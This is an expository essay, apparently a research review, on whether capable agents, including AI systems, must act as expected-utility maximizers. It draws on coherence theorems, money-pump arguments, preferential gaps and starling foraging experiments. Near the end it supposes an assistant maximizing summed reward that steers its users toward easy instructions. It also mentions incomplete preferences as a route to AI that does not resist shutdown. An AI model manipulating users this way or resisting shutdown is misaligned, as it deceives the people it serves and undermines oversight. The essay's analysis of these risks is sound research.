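# Does competent behavior imply expected-utility maximization? Evidence from theorems, foraging animals, people and AI agents

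## What it means to maximize expected utility, and what the alternative is

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Some AI safety researchers expect any sufficiently capable AI system to act as if it did this with a single utility function. They rely on the coherence argument, which holds that any other agent will accept a series of trades, called a money pump, that leaves it worse off than when it began. Whether competent agents behave like maximizers is partly an empirical question, which biologists have studied in animals since the 1970s.

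### A starling at a feeder

A starling that lands on a patch of ground finds food quickly at first and more slowly as the patch runs down. Eventually it can get more food by flying to a fresh patch than by staying. The standard model of this choice, the marginal value theorem, predicts how long the bird should stay to get the most food per unit of time. The best stay is longer when the average trip between patches is longer. In experiments during the 1980s, the model accurately predicted how much food starlings took per visit.

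Those experiments don't establish that starlings maximize their rate of intake. They kept the trip constant within a session, so a bird that attended only to its last trip would have behaved just like one that tracked the long-run average. *Starlings exploiting patches* (Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues, 1990) distinguished the two by varying the trip. Six captive birds had to "travel" by flying between two perches either five or 60 times, with the number drawn at random for each trip. They then hopped on another perch for crumbs, which took more and more hops to earn. The first reward came after one hop, the fifth after 28 in total, and the seventh after 106.

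The last trip carried no information about the next one, so the policy with the highest intake was to respond to the average trip and ignore the fluctuations. The birds instead took roughly 0.8 rewards more after a long trip than after a short one, and earlier trips had no detectable effect. They also adjusted less than they would have by applying the marginal value theorem to the last trip alone. For a second group of six birds, the experimenters changed the feeder so that it gave five rewards at a steady five hops each and then stopped. These birds usually took all five regardless of the trip, which is the maximizing policy.

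Cuthill and colleagues offer several explanations and don't settle on one. One is that starlings estimate travel time from a memory weighted heavily toward the latest trip. In their numerical work, giving some extra weight to recent trips reduced efficiency in certain environments but did better than averaging across a wide range of environments. A forager that can't tell how quickly conditions change might do well to use such a rule. Whichever explanation is right, the starlings' success under constant conditions was compatible with at least two ways of deciding, which could be told apart only when the environment changed.

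### Preferences, lotteries and the four axioms

A preference is a ranking of one option over another. A lottery, or prospect, is a list of outcomes with a probability attached to each, such as an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20, the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Utility was once a measure of pleasure. Contemporary decision theorists mostly treat it as a measure of preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, so "A has more utility than B" simply means that the agent prefers A to B. The expected utility of an act $A$ is then

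$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome.

The same entry gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, she still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. So a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to settle what to do, because the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities also matter. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by a positive number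 changes no decision.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for any agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it finds exactly as good as B.
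- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A or some third thing C to a gamble that gives B or C at the same odds.

Suppose an agent can either take a gamble that wins €20 or loses €10, or decline and keep what it has. Let winning have a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0. By continuity, there is some chance of winning at which the agent is indifferent between gambling and declining. If that chance is 40%, declining has a utility of 0.4. The agent must then accept the gamble when the chance of winning is 50%, since its expected utility is 0.5, and refuse it when the chance is one in three, since its expected utility is about 0.33. The one-in-three gamble breaks even in money on average, so this agent is slightly risk-averse, which the theory permits. By independence, the agent must also refuse the one-in-three gamble when a coin toss decides whether its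 choice counts, if it gets the same fixed prize whatever it chose when the choice doesn't count.

(The independence axiom is easy to confuse with the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which matters a good deal in animal experiments. That condition concerns the menu: the preference between two options shouldn't depend on which other options are on offer.)

Decision theorists call a proof of this kind a representation theorem, and they call preferences that obey the axioms coherent. The theorem takes preferences as given, and it doesn't limit what the agent may want or describe how the agent makes its choices.

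### Three things "maximizes" can mean

That silence leaves room for three claims that people often run together.

On the *process* reading of expected-utility maximization, the agent calculates each option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. On the *as-if* reading, the agent's choices match those of something that does this calculation, however the agent actually makes them. On the *global* reading, one fixed utility function predicts the agent's choices in every domain it acts in.

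Economists have mostly been content to claim that people choose as if they were maximizing expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Paul Samuelson's work on revealed preference, together with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, with shifting economic modeling from how people reason to what they choose. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality", thought this left out what needed explaining. He wanted a theory of rational behavior that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, describes a related split between philosophers, who typically take utilities to be psychologically real, and economists, who take them merely to represent preferences. He thinks the philosophers' view is better for describing agents, but that a theory of how agents ought to choose needs the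 economists' view.

Research on animals gives good reason to distinguish computing expected utility from behaving as if one did. In *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons*, Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and colleagues (2026) list simple rules for leaving a patch: go after a fixed number of items, after a fixed time, or after a spell without finding anything. They also point to a slime mold, a single giant cell with no neurons, which can solve shortest-path problems and balance its intake of several nutrients. In their own experiment, pigeons were about a fifth less likely at any given moment to leave a feeding platform when both platforms stood 75 cm high than when both were on the ground. The patch model predicts a difference in this direction, though all the birds met the conditions in the same order. But the setup broke an assumption of the model, because it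 had only two patches and the birds could revisit them at will. If the predicted pattern appears even when that assumption fails, it is weak evidence about what process produces it.

The as-if reading has a different problem, which is that it can fit any behavior. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) credits the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with the point that any history of behavior maximizes some utility function, namely one that ranks that exact history above every other. For example, a robot that lies on the ground twitching maximizes a utility function that ranks twitching highest. An as-if claim therefore rules out some behavior only if somebody names the utility function beforehand, or at least restricts what it may depend on. Foraging biologists do this by picking a *currency*, such as energy gained per unit of time, which is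 why the starlings could fail the test.

Most of the worry about AI depends on the global reading, because the worry is about what a system will do in situations its developers never tried. Evidence that a system acts as if it maximized something in one domain doesn't establish the global reading. An animal might forage as if it maximized energy and choose mates as if it maximized something else, with no stable rate of exchange between the two.

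### Rational in whose sense?

The word "rational" is ambiguous in a similar way, and Alex Kacelnik, the Oxford biologist who worked on the starling experiments, has distinguished three of its meanings. Philosophers and psychologists usually call a decision rational if the agent reached it by good reasoning from what it believed, even if it turned out badly. Economists call choices rational if they are consistent, whatever the agent wants and however it decides. Biologists call behavior rational if it maximizes fitness, which is roughly the contribution an animal makes to later generations through its own offspring and those of its relatives.

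Foraging theory connects the economists' sense to the biologists'. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) explain in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* that if natural selection has produced animals that behave as if they maximized some function, their choices should meet the conditions for a single scale of value that holds across contexts. This is reasonable to expect, but it is a hypothesis. An animal that always preferred less food to more would be consistent but would soon die. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, credit Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio with showing that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behavior.

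The coherence argument about AI similarly infers consistent choice from good performance. Testing this inference requires a definition of competence that doesn't already imply consistent choice. Competence should therefore mean success by an outside measure, such as food per hour, games won, money earned or software tasks finished. If it meant success at whatever the agent's own behavior happens to maximize, every agent would be competent, including the twitching robot.

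### Two pictures of capable AI

An agent is a *global utility maximizer* if one fixed utility function over states of the world predicts its behavior well in all domains. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as explicit utility functions and act to maximize them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds that sufficiently optimized agents will look coherent to us, since strong optimization would already have removed any waste we could spot.

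A *domain-bound heuristic system* succeeds by following rules fitted to particular kinds of situation, and no single utility function predicts its behavior across them. The best-known critics of the maximizer picture don't all assert this alternative outright. Shah claims that the coherence theorems don't imply goal-directed behavior. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, has argued that how goal-directed advanced systems become will depend on how people train them. Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed that superhuman ability could come from a large collection of AI services, each built for a bounded task, with no unified agent behind them.

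DragonGod (2023), a pseudonymous forum writer, states the heuristic picture more bluntly in *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a post the writer calls low-confidence speculation. On this view, intelligent systems run whatever computations correlated with success in the past, and their values are influences that become active in particular contexts. DragonGod argues that people and other animals fit this description, and that trained neural networks probably do too. One commenter grants that current systems aren't coherent maximizers but still expects somebody to build one, perhaps with AI help. Another observes that a system with loose, changeable values could deliberately build a strict maximizer, for instance by wrapping a mind in a loop that scores plans. A third thinks agents resolve the conflicts among the things they care about most but never become maximizers globally. AI Impacts also takes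 a middle position, that any system with preferences is under some pressure toward coherence, but that this pressure may often be too weak to matter.

Both pictures predict high scores on tasks like the ones a system trained on, so high scores can't distinguish them, but trade-offs across domains might. Suppose an AI purchasing agent will pay up to €50 to get a shipment of laptops a day sooner. If it is maximizing one utility function over money and time, it should pay about the same to save an equally valuable day on a shipment of chairs, however its user words the request. A system with separate rules for separate jobs might pay €50 in one case and €500 in the other, even though no difference in the consequences explains the gap. The tester has to hold the agent's circumstances fixed, because an agent whose wealth or hunger has changed may make different trade-offs without being inconsistent.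 Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000 while a pauper can't.

Maximizers and heuristic systems also respond differently when the environment changes. Once a maximizer has learned of the change, it switches to whatever now scores highest on the utility function it had before. A heuristic system keeps applying its rule and makes whatever errors result. The starlings look like heuristic systems by this test, and they had time to learn, since the analysis used only the last six of their 12 to 14 days under the final conditions. But Cuthill and colleagues raise the possibility that starlings are built to expect long trips to come in runs, as they may in the wild. A bird with that expectation would be maximizing expected utility, given its belief, when it stayed longer after a long trip. A fixed rule and a persistent false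 belief can produce the same mistakes in one experiment, so to tell them apart, researchers need to change the environment in several different ways and check whether any single belief accounts for all the errors.

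## What the coherence theorems prove about capable agents

If the coherence argument worked, nobody would need to test advanced AI systems the way biologists tested starlings. It would be enough to know that a system was sufficiently capable. Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in 2007, and Yudkowsky later set it out in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Yudkowsky grants at the start that an AI has no reason to care how popular expected utility is in textbooks. He appeals instead to the losses that other agents risk. In steps:

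1. If an agent violates any of the four axioms, a trader can offer it a series of trades, each acceptable to it, that leaves it worse off by its own standards.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems won't fall for this.
3. So sufficiently capable AI systems will satisfy the axioms.
4. An agent that satisfies the axioms acts as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function.
5. So sufficiently capable AI systems will act as if they maximized expected utility.

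Step 4 is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which nobody disputes. People disagree about steps 1 and 2, and about whether step 5, if true, would let us predict anything about what the systems will do.

The case for step 2 is that developers work hard to make systems competent and drop the less competent ones, and that AI increasingly does part of this work. If giving things away for nothing is a kind of incompetence, this work should remove it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, makes the more cautious claim that competition may, over time, select for agents that behave like maximizers, even if nobody designed them to.

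Other arguments about AI risk depend on the conclusion that capable agents maximize expected utility. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows that power is in a sense useful for most final goals an agent might have, but his proofs cover only agents that maximize expected utility. He calls expected-utility maximization a substantive assumption and doubts that the coherence argument can justify it.

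### Going round in a circle

The argument is strongest against cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to trade what it has for anything it prefers. It starts with A. A trader charges it a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The agent wanted every trade, but it now has A again and three dollars less. The trader can repeat this until the agent runs out of money.

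You might think that a clever agent would see the third trade coming and refuse the first. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, argue that foresight isn't enough. Imagine that the agent owns A and knows it will get up to three offers, and that accepting any of them ends the dealing:

- First offer: pay a dollar and keep A.
- Second offer: swap A for B.
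- Third offer: swap A for C.

The agent can work out that it would accept the third offer, because it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with C, and it prefers B to C, so it would accept the second offer too. This means that refusing the first offer would leave it with B. If it prefers A minus a dollar to B, it pays the dollar to stop its own later choices from leaving it with B, even though it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

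Philosophers had known for about two decades of pumps that work on agents with foresight, but the earlier ones needed the awkward assumption that the agent would trust itself to act rationally even at points it could reach only by acting irrationally. A pump like the one above doesn't need that assumption, because the agent concludes at every step that it should stop.

So a cycle of strict preferences is a liability for an agent that meets a trader who can exploit it. But avoiding cycles is a much weaker condition than satisfying the four axioms, and step 1 covers all four.

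### What the theorems assume

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the results that AI safety researchers had cited as "coherence theorems". He found none proving that an agent risks pursuing a *dominated strategy* unless it can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none.

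| Result | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms | The agent acts as if it maximized expected utility |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences satisfy a similar list of axioms | The same, with probabilities that come from the agent and not from outside |
| Dutch book arguments | The agent bets at odds that match its degrees of belief | A bookmaker can guarantee it a loss if those beliefs break the laws of probability |
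| Cox | Degrees of belief satisfy certain axioms | They behave like probabilities |
| Complete class | Preferences are complete and transitive | A policy escapes domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out |

The representation theorems in the first two rows assume the axioms and don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the argument, but it assumes two of the four axioms.

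Rohin Shah replied that this was mostly an attack on a label. He argued that English descriptions of a theorem always leave out some of its assumptions, and that Thornley was using an odd definition of "coherence theorem". Shah also offered a small theorem. If an agent names a price for every possible swap, and no sequence of swaps can leave it with what it started with but less money, then its preferences can't form a cycle. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it establishes only the absence of cycles. The theorem assumes completeness, since an agent that can price every swap can compare any two options.

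By the end of the exchange they agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or just left things out. Shah also said he had already made the same basic criticism in other words, namely that no coherence argument forces an agent to have preferences.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, complains instead that critics concentrate on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which he barely counts as a coherence theorem. He prefers results such as Savage's theorem and the complete class theorem, which don't need probabilities to be supplied in advance. This is a fair point about probabilities, but those results also assume completeness, so step 1 still needs a separate argument that incomplete preferences lead to losses.

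### Gaps in an agent's preferences

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. An agent that has to choose may still do neither, because indifference is only one of two ways to lack a preference. Adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes them. If you are indifferent between two piles of ten one-dollar bills, you will prefer whichever pile gets an eleventh. In Thornley's example, the choice is between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you may have no preference either before or after someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with even one such gap violates completeness, and no single utility function represents its preferences.

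In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends completeness with a pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang had suggested earlier. The agent prefers the egg (A) to the same egg with a chip in it (A-minus), and has a gap between the album (B) and each of the eggs. It starts with the unchipped egg. A trader offers to swap the album for it, and since the agent doesn't prefer the egg, it may accept. The trader then offers the chipped egg for the album, and the agent may accept that too. It ends up with a chipped egg when it could have kept the unchipped one.

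An agent with gaps in its preferences is permitted to make each trade, but not required to, as the agent with cyclic preferences was. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) argues that agents that violate completeness *may* therefore pursue dominated strategies, but nobody can show that they must. An agent that picks at random and meets such traders every day will still probably make the bad sequence of trades at some point, so an agent with gaps needs some way to exclude that sequence.

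Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down the good egg when it took the album, so under this rule it refuses to trade the album for the chipped egg, which it likes less than the good egg. Refusing doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it never preferred the chipped egg to the album.

The rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences somewhere else, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and reasons about its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces X and Y, and the rule forbids X because X is worse than A. The agent must take Y, which is a problem only if it likes Y less than X. In that case, by transitivity, Y is also worse than A, so everything on offer is worse than what the agent gave up. An agent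 that knew this was coming wouldn't have given up A. An agent that lacks this foresight can lose out, but Thornley would blame its ignorance and not its preferences.

The rule requires memory. An agent that owns the album and is offered the chipped egg must refuse if it used to own the good egg, but otherwise it may accept. Gustafsson doesn't allow this, because his arguments use a principle called Decision-Tree Separability, under which the rational choice at any point depends only on what can still happen. An egg that the agent gave up earlier shouldn't matter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) instead treats the success of rules like Thornley's as a reason to doubt the principle.

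That dispute is about rationality, and we don't need to settle it to forecast what machines will do. An AI agent that logs its transactions can easily check what it has turned down. Another objection to Thornley is that anyone who can build an agent with gaps in its preferences and a rule can just as easily build one with complete preferences and no rule. That may well be true, and it's a reason to think complete preferences are simpler to engineer. But it doesn't restore step 1, because the agent with gaps still isn't losing anything.

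Dropping completeness also undermines the money pumps for the other axioms because, as Barrington notes, they assume it too. Even if we assume completeness, the case for continuity is weak. An agent violates continuity if, for example, it prefers A to B and B to C, but would take B over any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Such an agent will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. These payments aren't a guaranteed loss, even if they look strange, because each one removes a risk of C.

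### Do the gaps survive?

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turned the reply to the completeness pump into theorems. It argues against a claim by Wentworth and David Lorell that agents with incomplete preferences play dominated strategies. The paper calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never in fact accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

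When an agent faces no uncertainty, it needs only to avoid preference cycles that contain at least one strict preference to be unexploitable. It doesn't have to look ahead for this, but it does have to plan to be opportunistic. Petersen proposes a choice rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which the agent picks any currently acceptable plan that wasn't worse than another currently acceptable plan at an earlier point. An agent that follows this rule is opportunistic under certainty. It is also opportunistic under uncertainty if it works backward from its possible final choices, even when the chance of an event depends on what it plans to do afterward.

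After the agent has swapped the good egg for the album, it will refuse the chipped egg, just as it would if it preferred the album to the chipped egg. If every choice fills in a gap like this, a long-lived agent might end up acting as though its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling, and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent can foresee the possible choices, since the agent is only carrying out one of several plans that were acceptable at the start. When unforeseen options appear, some gaps do get filled in. But if the options fall into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options within a class and none across classes, the number of options among which its choice remains arbitrary never falls below the number of classes. The example has two classes, the eggs and the album, so the agent's choice between the good egg and the album always remains arbitrary.

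Wentworth objected that the agent chooses a plan at the outset and from then on behaves like an agent with complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the trammelling happens at the beginning. He cares about the agent's behavior because the practical motive for studying incomplete preferences is Thornley's proposal for AI systems that don't resist shutdown. Petersen replied that if the agent gets the same options again, it may choose differently, which an agent with a strict preference wouldn't do.

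Wentworth's point seems right for a single run. An observer who watches a system carry out one long plan could mistake it for a maximizer. But after a restart with the same options, the system may follow a plan that only a different utility function would explain. An indifferent maximizer might also vary between runs, but a small bonus on one option would make it choose that option every time, while an agent with a gap in its preferences could still choose either. Experimenters can therefore look for gaps in an AI system by adding small bonuses and running it many times.

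### Any behavior maximizes something

Shah uses the example of a twitching robot to show that any behavior maximizes some utility function over whole histories. That would be true even if all the money-pump arguments succeeded. It is also true of the agent that paid three dollars to go from A back to A. Perhaps the agent wanted C on Tuesday, B on Wednesday and A on Thursday, and thought the variety was worth three dollars. Under that description, its preferences aren't circular and it hasn't lost anything.

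Real people have preferences like that. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The customer wanted to spend some time in Paris and then come back.

Beliefs give an observer even more freedom to interpret behavior as expected-utility maximization. Adam Bales, a philosopher who examined the coherence argument in 2023, points out that the observer can adjust both the probabilities and the utilities until they fit. Levine similarly reports that, without further assumptions, nobody can work out both an agent's goal and its model of the world from its behavior, because many pairs fit equally well. So step 5 may be true of capable AI systems in the same way that it is true of rocks.

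Wentworth thinks this objection misleads people, and argues that the theorems have content once somebody says what the resources are. Suppose money, energy or time counts as a resource, and the agent has no preferences about how it spends resources apart from what they get it. Then if it spends resources to move from Y to X, we can infer that it prefers X to Y. If it could have reached the same place with fewer resources whatever the world was like, it has wasted some, and it isn't maximizing expected utility in the relevant sense. The agent doesn't have to value the resource for itself, as long as it can exchange it for something it does value. Wentworth would expect the theorems to yield substantive predictions even about a bacterium looking for food, and he adds that those predictions could turn out false.

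Shah mostly agrees with this. He objects to people going straight from "the system is intelligent" to "the system is dangerous" without a premise about resources. Assuming that a system doesn't waste money gives the argument testable content but makes it less general, because the conclusion no longer follows from capability alone.

Wentworth also raises a problem for his own side. An ideal financial market wastes no resources in the sense of the theorems, yet in general no single utility function represents what it does. He attributes this to internal state, meaning that the market's next move depends on what has happened inside it as well as on the options available. A committee whose members can each veto a trade is similar. If one member wants the egg and another wants the album, the committee will refuse to swap either for the other, and no series of trades will take it from the good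 egg to the chipped one. Wentworth guesses that the right theorem, which nobody has found yet, will show that efficient systems are equivalent to markets of maximizers. If so, efficiency by itself wouldn't make an AI system a global utility maximizer.

Some theorems do start from competence. Levine describes one by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that keep doing nearly as well as possible when an experimenter alters parts of their environment and tells them about the change. If the experimenter already knows such an agent's utility function, they can use its choices to reconstruct an approximate model of what causes what in that environment. They gradually vary a probability and note where the agent switches from one action to another. Competence across many environments therefore implies something about the model behind an agent's choices, but this theorem can't establish that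 the agent has one utility function, because it assumes that it does.

### A pressure toward coherence

Grace accepts that any behavior could be coherent but denies that this settles the matter. She argues that forecasting depends on how probable different behaviors are, and that an agent's internal preferences can conflict even when an observer could make sense of what it does. She compares two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple is happy sitting there, while the second couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. We'd expect the second car to drive off eventually.

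Her AI example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6, a dollar more than at the start, for a membership that excludes the morning classes. One could invent a utility function that fits these choices. But if the assistant is weighing money against gym access inconsistently, there is a reason to fix it, and the pressure could come from the assistant itself, from developers who want a better product, or from competitors that don't waste money.

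Grace also expects repairs to preserve most of what an agent already wanted. An agent that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting some exact sequence of purchases. It will then waste less and make more progress in one direction, as a company would if it stopped rotating between three chief executives with different plans. She therefore thinks coherence pressure makes agents more goal-directed in the ordinary sense and at least slightly more dangerous.

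She doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Humans still violate the independence axiom in well-known choice problems, even though the pressure could have acted on them for hundreds of thousands of years. This doesn't show that AI systems will be equally slow, because computers have achieved other things much faster than evolution did. If a system has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, the argument may not apply to it directly, although its makers' preferences could have a similar effect.

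The pressure from the agent itself looks like the weakest of the three. Grace admits it isn't clear that an incoherent agent should want to reform by its own standards, and Bales illustrates the difficulty with an example. Suppose an AI that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A is designing its successor. To make the successor transitive, it has to drop one of these preferences, say by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then spend resources to get A when it could have had C, which the designer considers a waste of resources on a worse outcome.

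The pressure developers put on an AI depends on what they reward. Barrington considers an AI with an absolute duty not to kill, which it ignores only when the risk of killing is very small. Suppose it points a revolver at a woman, with one of the 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is in line, pulling the trigger kills her and not pulling it leads to many other deaths. If an empty chamber is in line, pulling the trigger only frightens her. If the AI knew which case it was in, it wouldn't pull the trigger in either one, because the duty forbids it in the first and there's no point in the second. When it doesn't know, it pulls the trigger, because the 1% risk is small enough to ignore and many lives may be at stake. This violates the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence.

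Barrington argues that training wouldn't remove the quirk if developers penalized the risks the system took as well as the results. For example, they might punish it for prescribing a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient lives. A system trained this way gets less reward if it becomes a maximizer of good outcomes. It is still maximizing expected reward, but that reward depends on the risks it takes along the way, so the reward isn't a utility function over states of the world, which is the kind that worries people.

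### What coherence costs

Bales concludes that capable AI systems probably won't satisfy all the axioms, because the disadvantages of doing so plausibly outweigh the benefits. The benefits are smaller than they appear in money-pump arguments. An agent loses money this way only if it meets a trader who knows its preferences, wants to take advantage of them, and owns the goods that the trades require. Such a trader could often exploit the agent by other methods, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect it against lies, threats or someone with better information about the stock market.

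The effort spent making a system coherent could instead go to something else, such as teaching it more about finance. Coherence also takes computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a 2022 result by Modibo Camara that for a large class of utility functions, no practical algorithm makes choices that satisfy the axioms and maximize the function. An agent with such a utility function can get close to the maximum of what it originally valued only if it is somewhat inconsistent. Insisting on coherence makes this agent perform worse, which is the opposite of what step 2 requires. The result doesn't cover every agent, because some simple utility functions are easy to maximize, and a coarse description of the world also makes the problem easier.

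Bales also points to organizations that survive fierce competition without coherent preferences. Suppose a company board is choosing among three plans, which Alice ranks Z, X, Y, Bob ranks X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks Y, Z, X. Majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the board has the cyclic preferences that the money pump exploits. Yet many boards decide by majority vote. The example is suggestive at best, because boards also have chairs, agendas and a reluctance to reopen decisions, any of which could keep a cycle from doing damage. But it shows that an institution can be vulnerable to a money pump in theory and still do well in practice.

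Bales's argument still allows a weaker prediction, that optimization will push AI systems *toward* coherence, mostly in situations that they encounter often and where exploitation is a real danger. This would produce local coherence, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends something similar as a design goal. A good tool has consistent aims within a task, and different aims in the next task if its user wants something else.

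That can be harder to arrange than it sounds. Suppose developers give an assistant a reward $R(s,c)$ that depends on the state of the world $s$ and the current instruction $c$, hoping that it will pursue each instruction separately. If the assistant cares about its total reward over time,

$$U = \sum_{t} R(s_t, c_t),$$

it has one utility function after all, and a reason to steer its users toward instructions that are easy to satisfy. An assistant that treats each task separately has no such reason, though it could score just as well on every individual task.

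### What theory leaves to evidence

The strength of the pressure toward coherence depends on quantities that no theorem supplies. One is how often an agent meets traders who can exploit it. Suppose the cyclic agent makes 10,000 trades for each trader it meets who knows its preferences, and that it notices the exploitation and stops after one round. It then loses three dollars per 10,000 trades, and even an inexpensive repair might cost more than it saves. The loss could be much larger for an AI model, because a trader who discovers a cycle in one copy's preferences can exploit it in every other copy.

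The size of the loss from each violation also matters. An agent that weighs time against money inconsistently wastes some of both, even when no trader is exploiting it. Such losses could be large for a business that makes millions of similar decisions, or trivial for an animal that rarely faces the same choice twice. But avoiding them takes computation and effort that the agent could use for something else.

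Whether a choice counts as a mistake also depends on how narrowly the observer describes outcomes. The customer who flew to Paris and back paid two fares for nothing if only money and location count, but no customer could ever make a mistake if the entire itinerary counts. A useful test needs a description somewhere in between, and the observer has to choose it beforehand, as foraging biologists do with their currencies.

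## How optimal foraging models turn maximization into predictions

Once they have picked a currency, foraging biologists calculate how an animal would behave if it got as much of it as it could. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, sorts the assumptions of such a model into three kinds:

- The *decision* is what the animal controls, such as which prey to attack or how long to stay in a patch.
- The *currency* is what the model assumes the animal maximizes. In the classic models this is the long-term average rate of net energy intake.
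- The *constraints* are the facts that limit how much of the currency each decision can bring in, such as how often the animal meets prey, how long it takes to eat them, and what it knows.

The approach dates from 1966, when *The American Naturalist* published two papers back to back, one by Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka and the other by J. M. Emlen. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Pianka (1988) recalls that foraging theory "literally did not exist in 1965". He gives MacArthur nearly all the credit and says his own main contribution was the table that summarized their results. By 1977 the field was large enough that Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov's *Optimal foraging* sorted it into four problems: what to eat, which patches to feed in, how long to stay in each, and how to move around.

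Energy is a stand-in for fitness, which is hard to measure directly. Pyke (2019) points out in *Optimal Foraging Theory* that it is hard to imagine an experiment that varies how long an animal stays in each patch and then counts its offspring. Net energy is a reasonable substitute for fitness when a hummingbird drinks nectar, which provides little besides energy, but a worse one when an animal's food contains toxins or the animal might be eaten while it feeds.

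### Which prey to eat

The prey model describes a forager that meets food items one at a time and either eats each one or walks on. It can't search while it is handling an item. Suppose it meets items of type $i$ at a rate of $\lambda_i$ per second of searching and attacks them with probability $p_i$. Each item yields $e_i$ units of energy and takes $h_i$ seconds to handle. For every second of searching, the forager gains $\sum_i \lambda_i p_i e_i$ units and spends another $\sum_i \lambda_i p_i h_i$ seconds on handling, so its overall rate of intake is

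$$R = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i p_i e_i}{1 + \sum_i \lambda_i p_i h_i}.$$

The decision is the set of probabilities $p_i$. Suppose there are two types of prey. Type 1 yields 10 units for 2 seconds of handling and type 2 yields 4 units for 2 seconds, so their *profitabilities*, $e_i/h_i$, are 5 and 2 units per second. The forager should always eat type 1. When it comes across a type 2 item, it can earn 2 units per second by eating it or walk on and earn whatever it averages on type 1 alone. It should walk on if

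$$\frac{10\lambda_1}{1+2\lambda_1} > 2,$$

which simplifies to $\lambda_1 > 1/3$. So it should ignore type 2 once it meets type 1 more often than once every 3 seconds of searching.

For example, if the animal meets type 1 every 2 seconds, it gains 2.5 units per second by eating only type 1. If it also ate type 2, which it meets every 2 seconds as well, its rate would fall to about 2.3. But if it meets type 1 only every 8 seconds, it gains 1 unit per second by eating only type 1 and about 1.4 by eating both.

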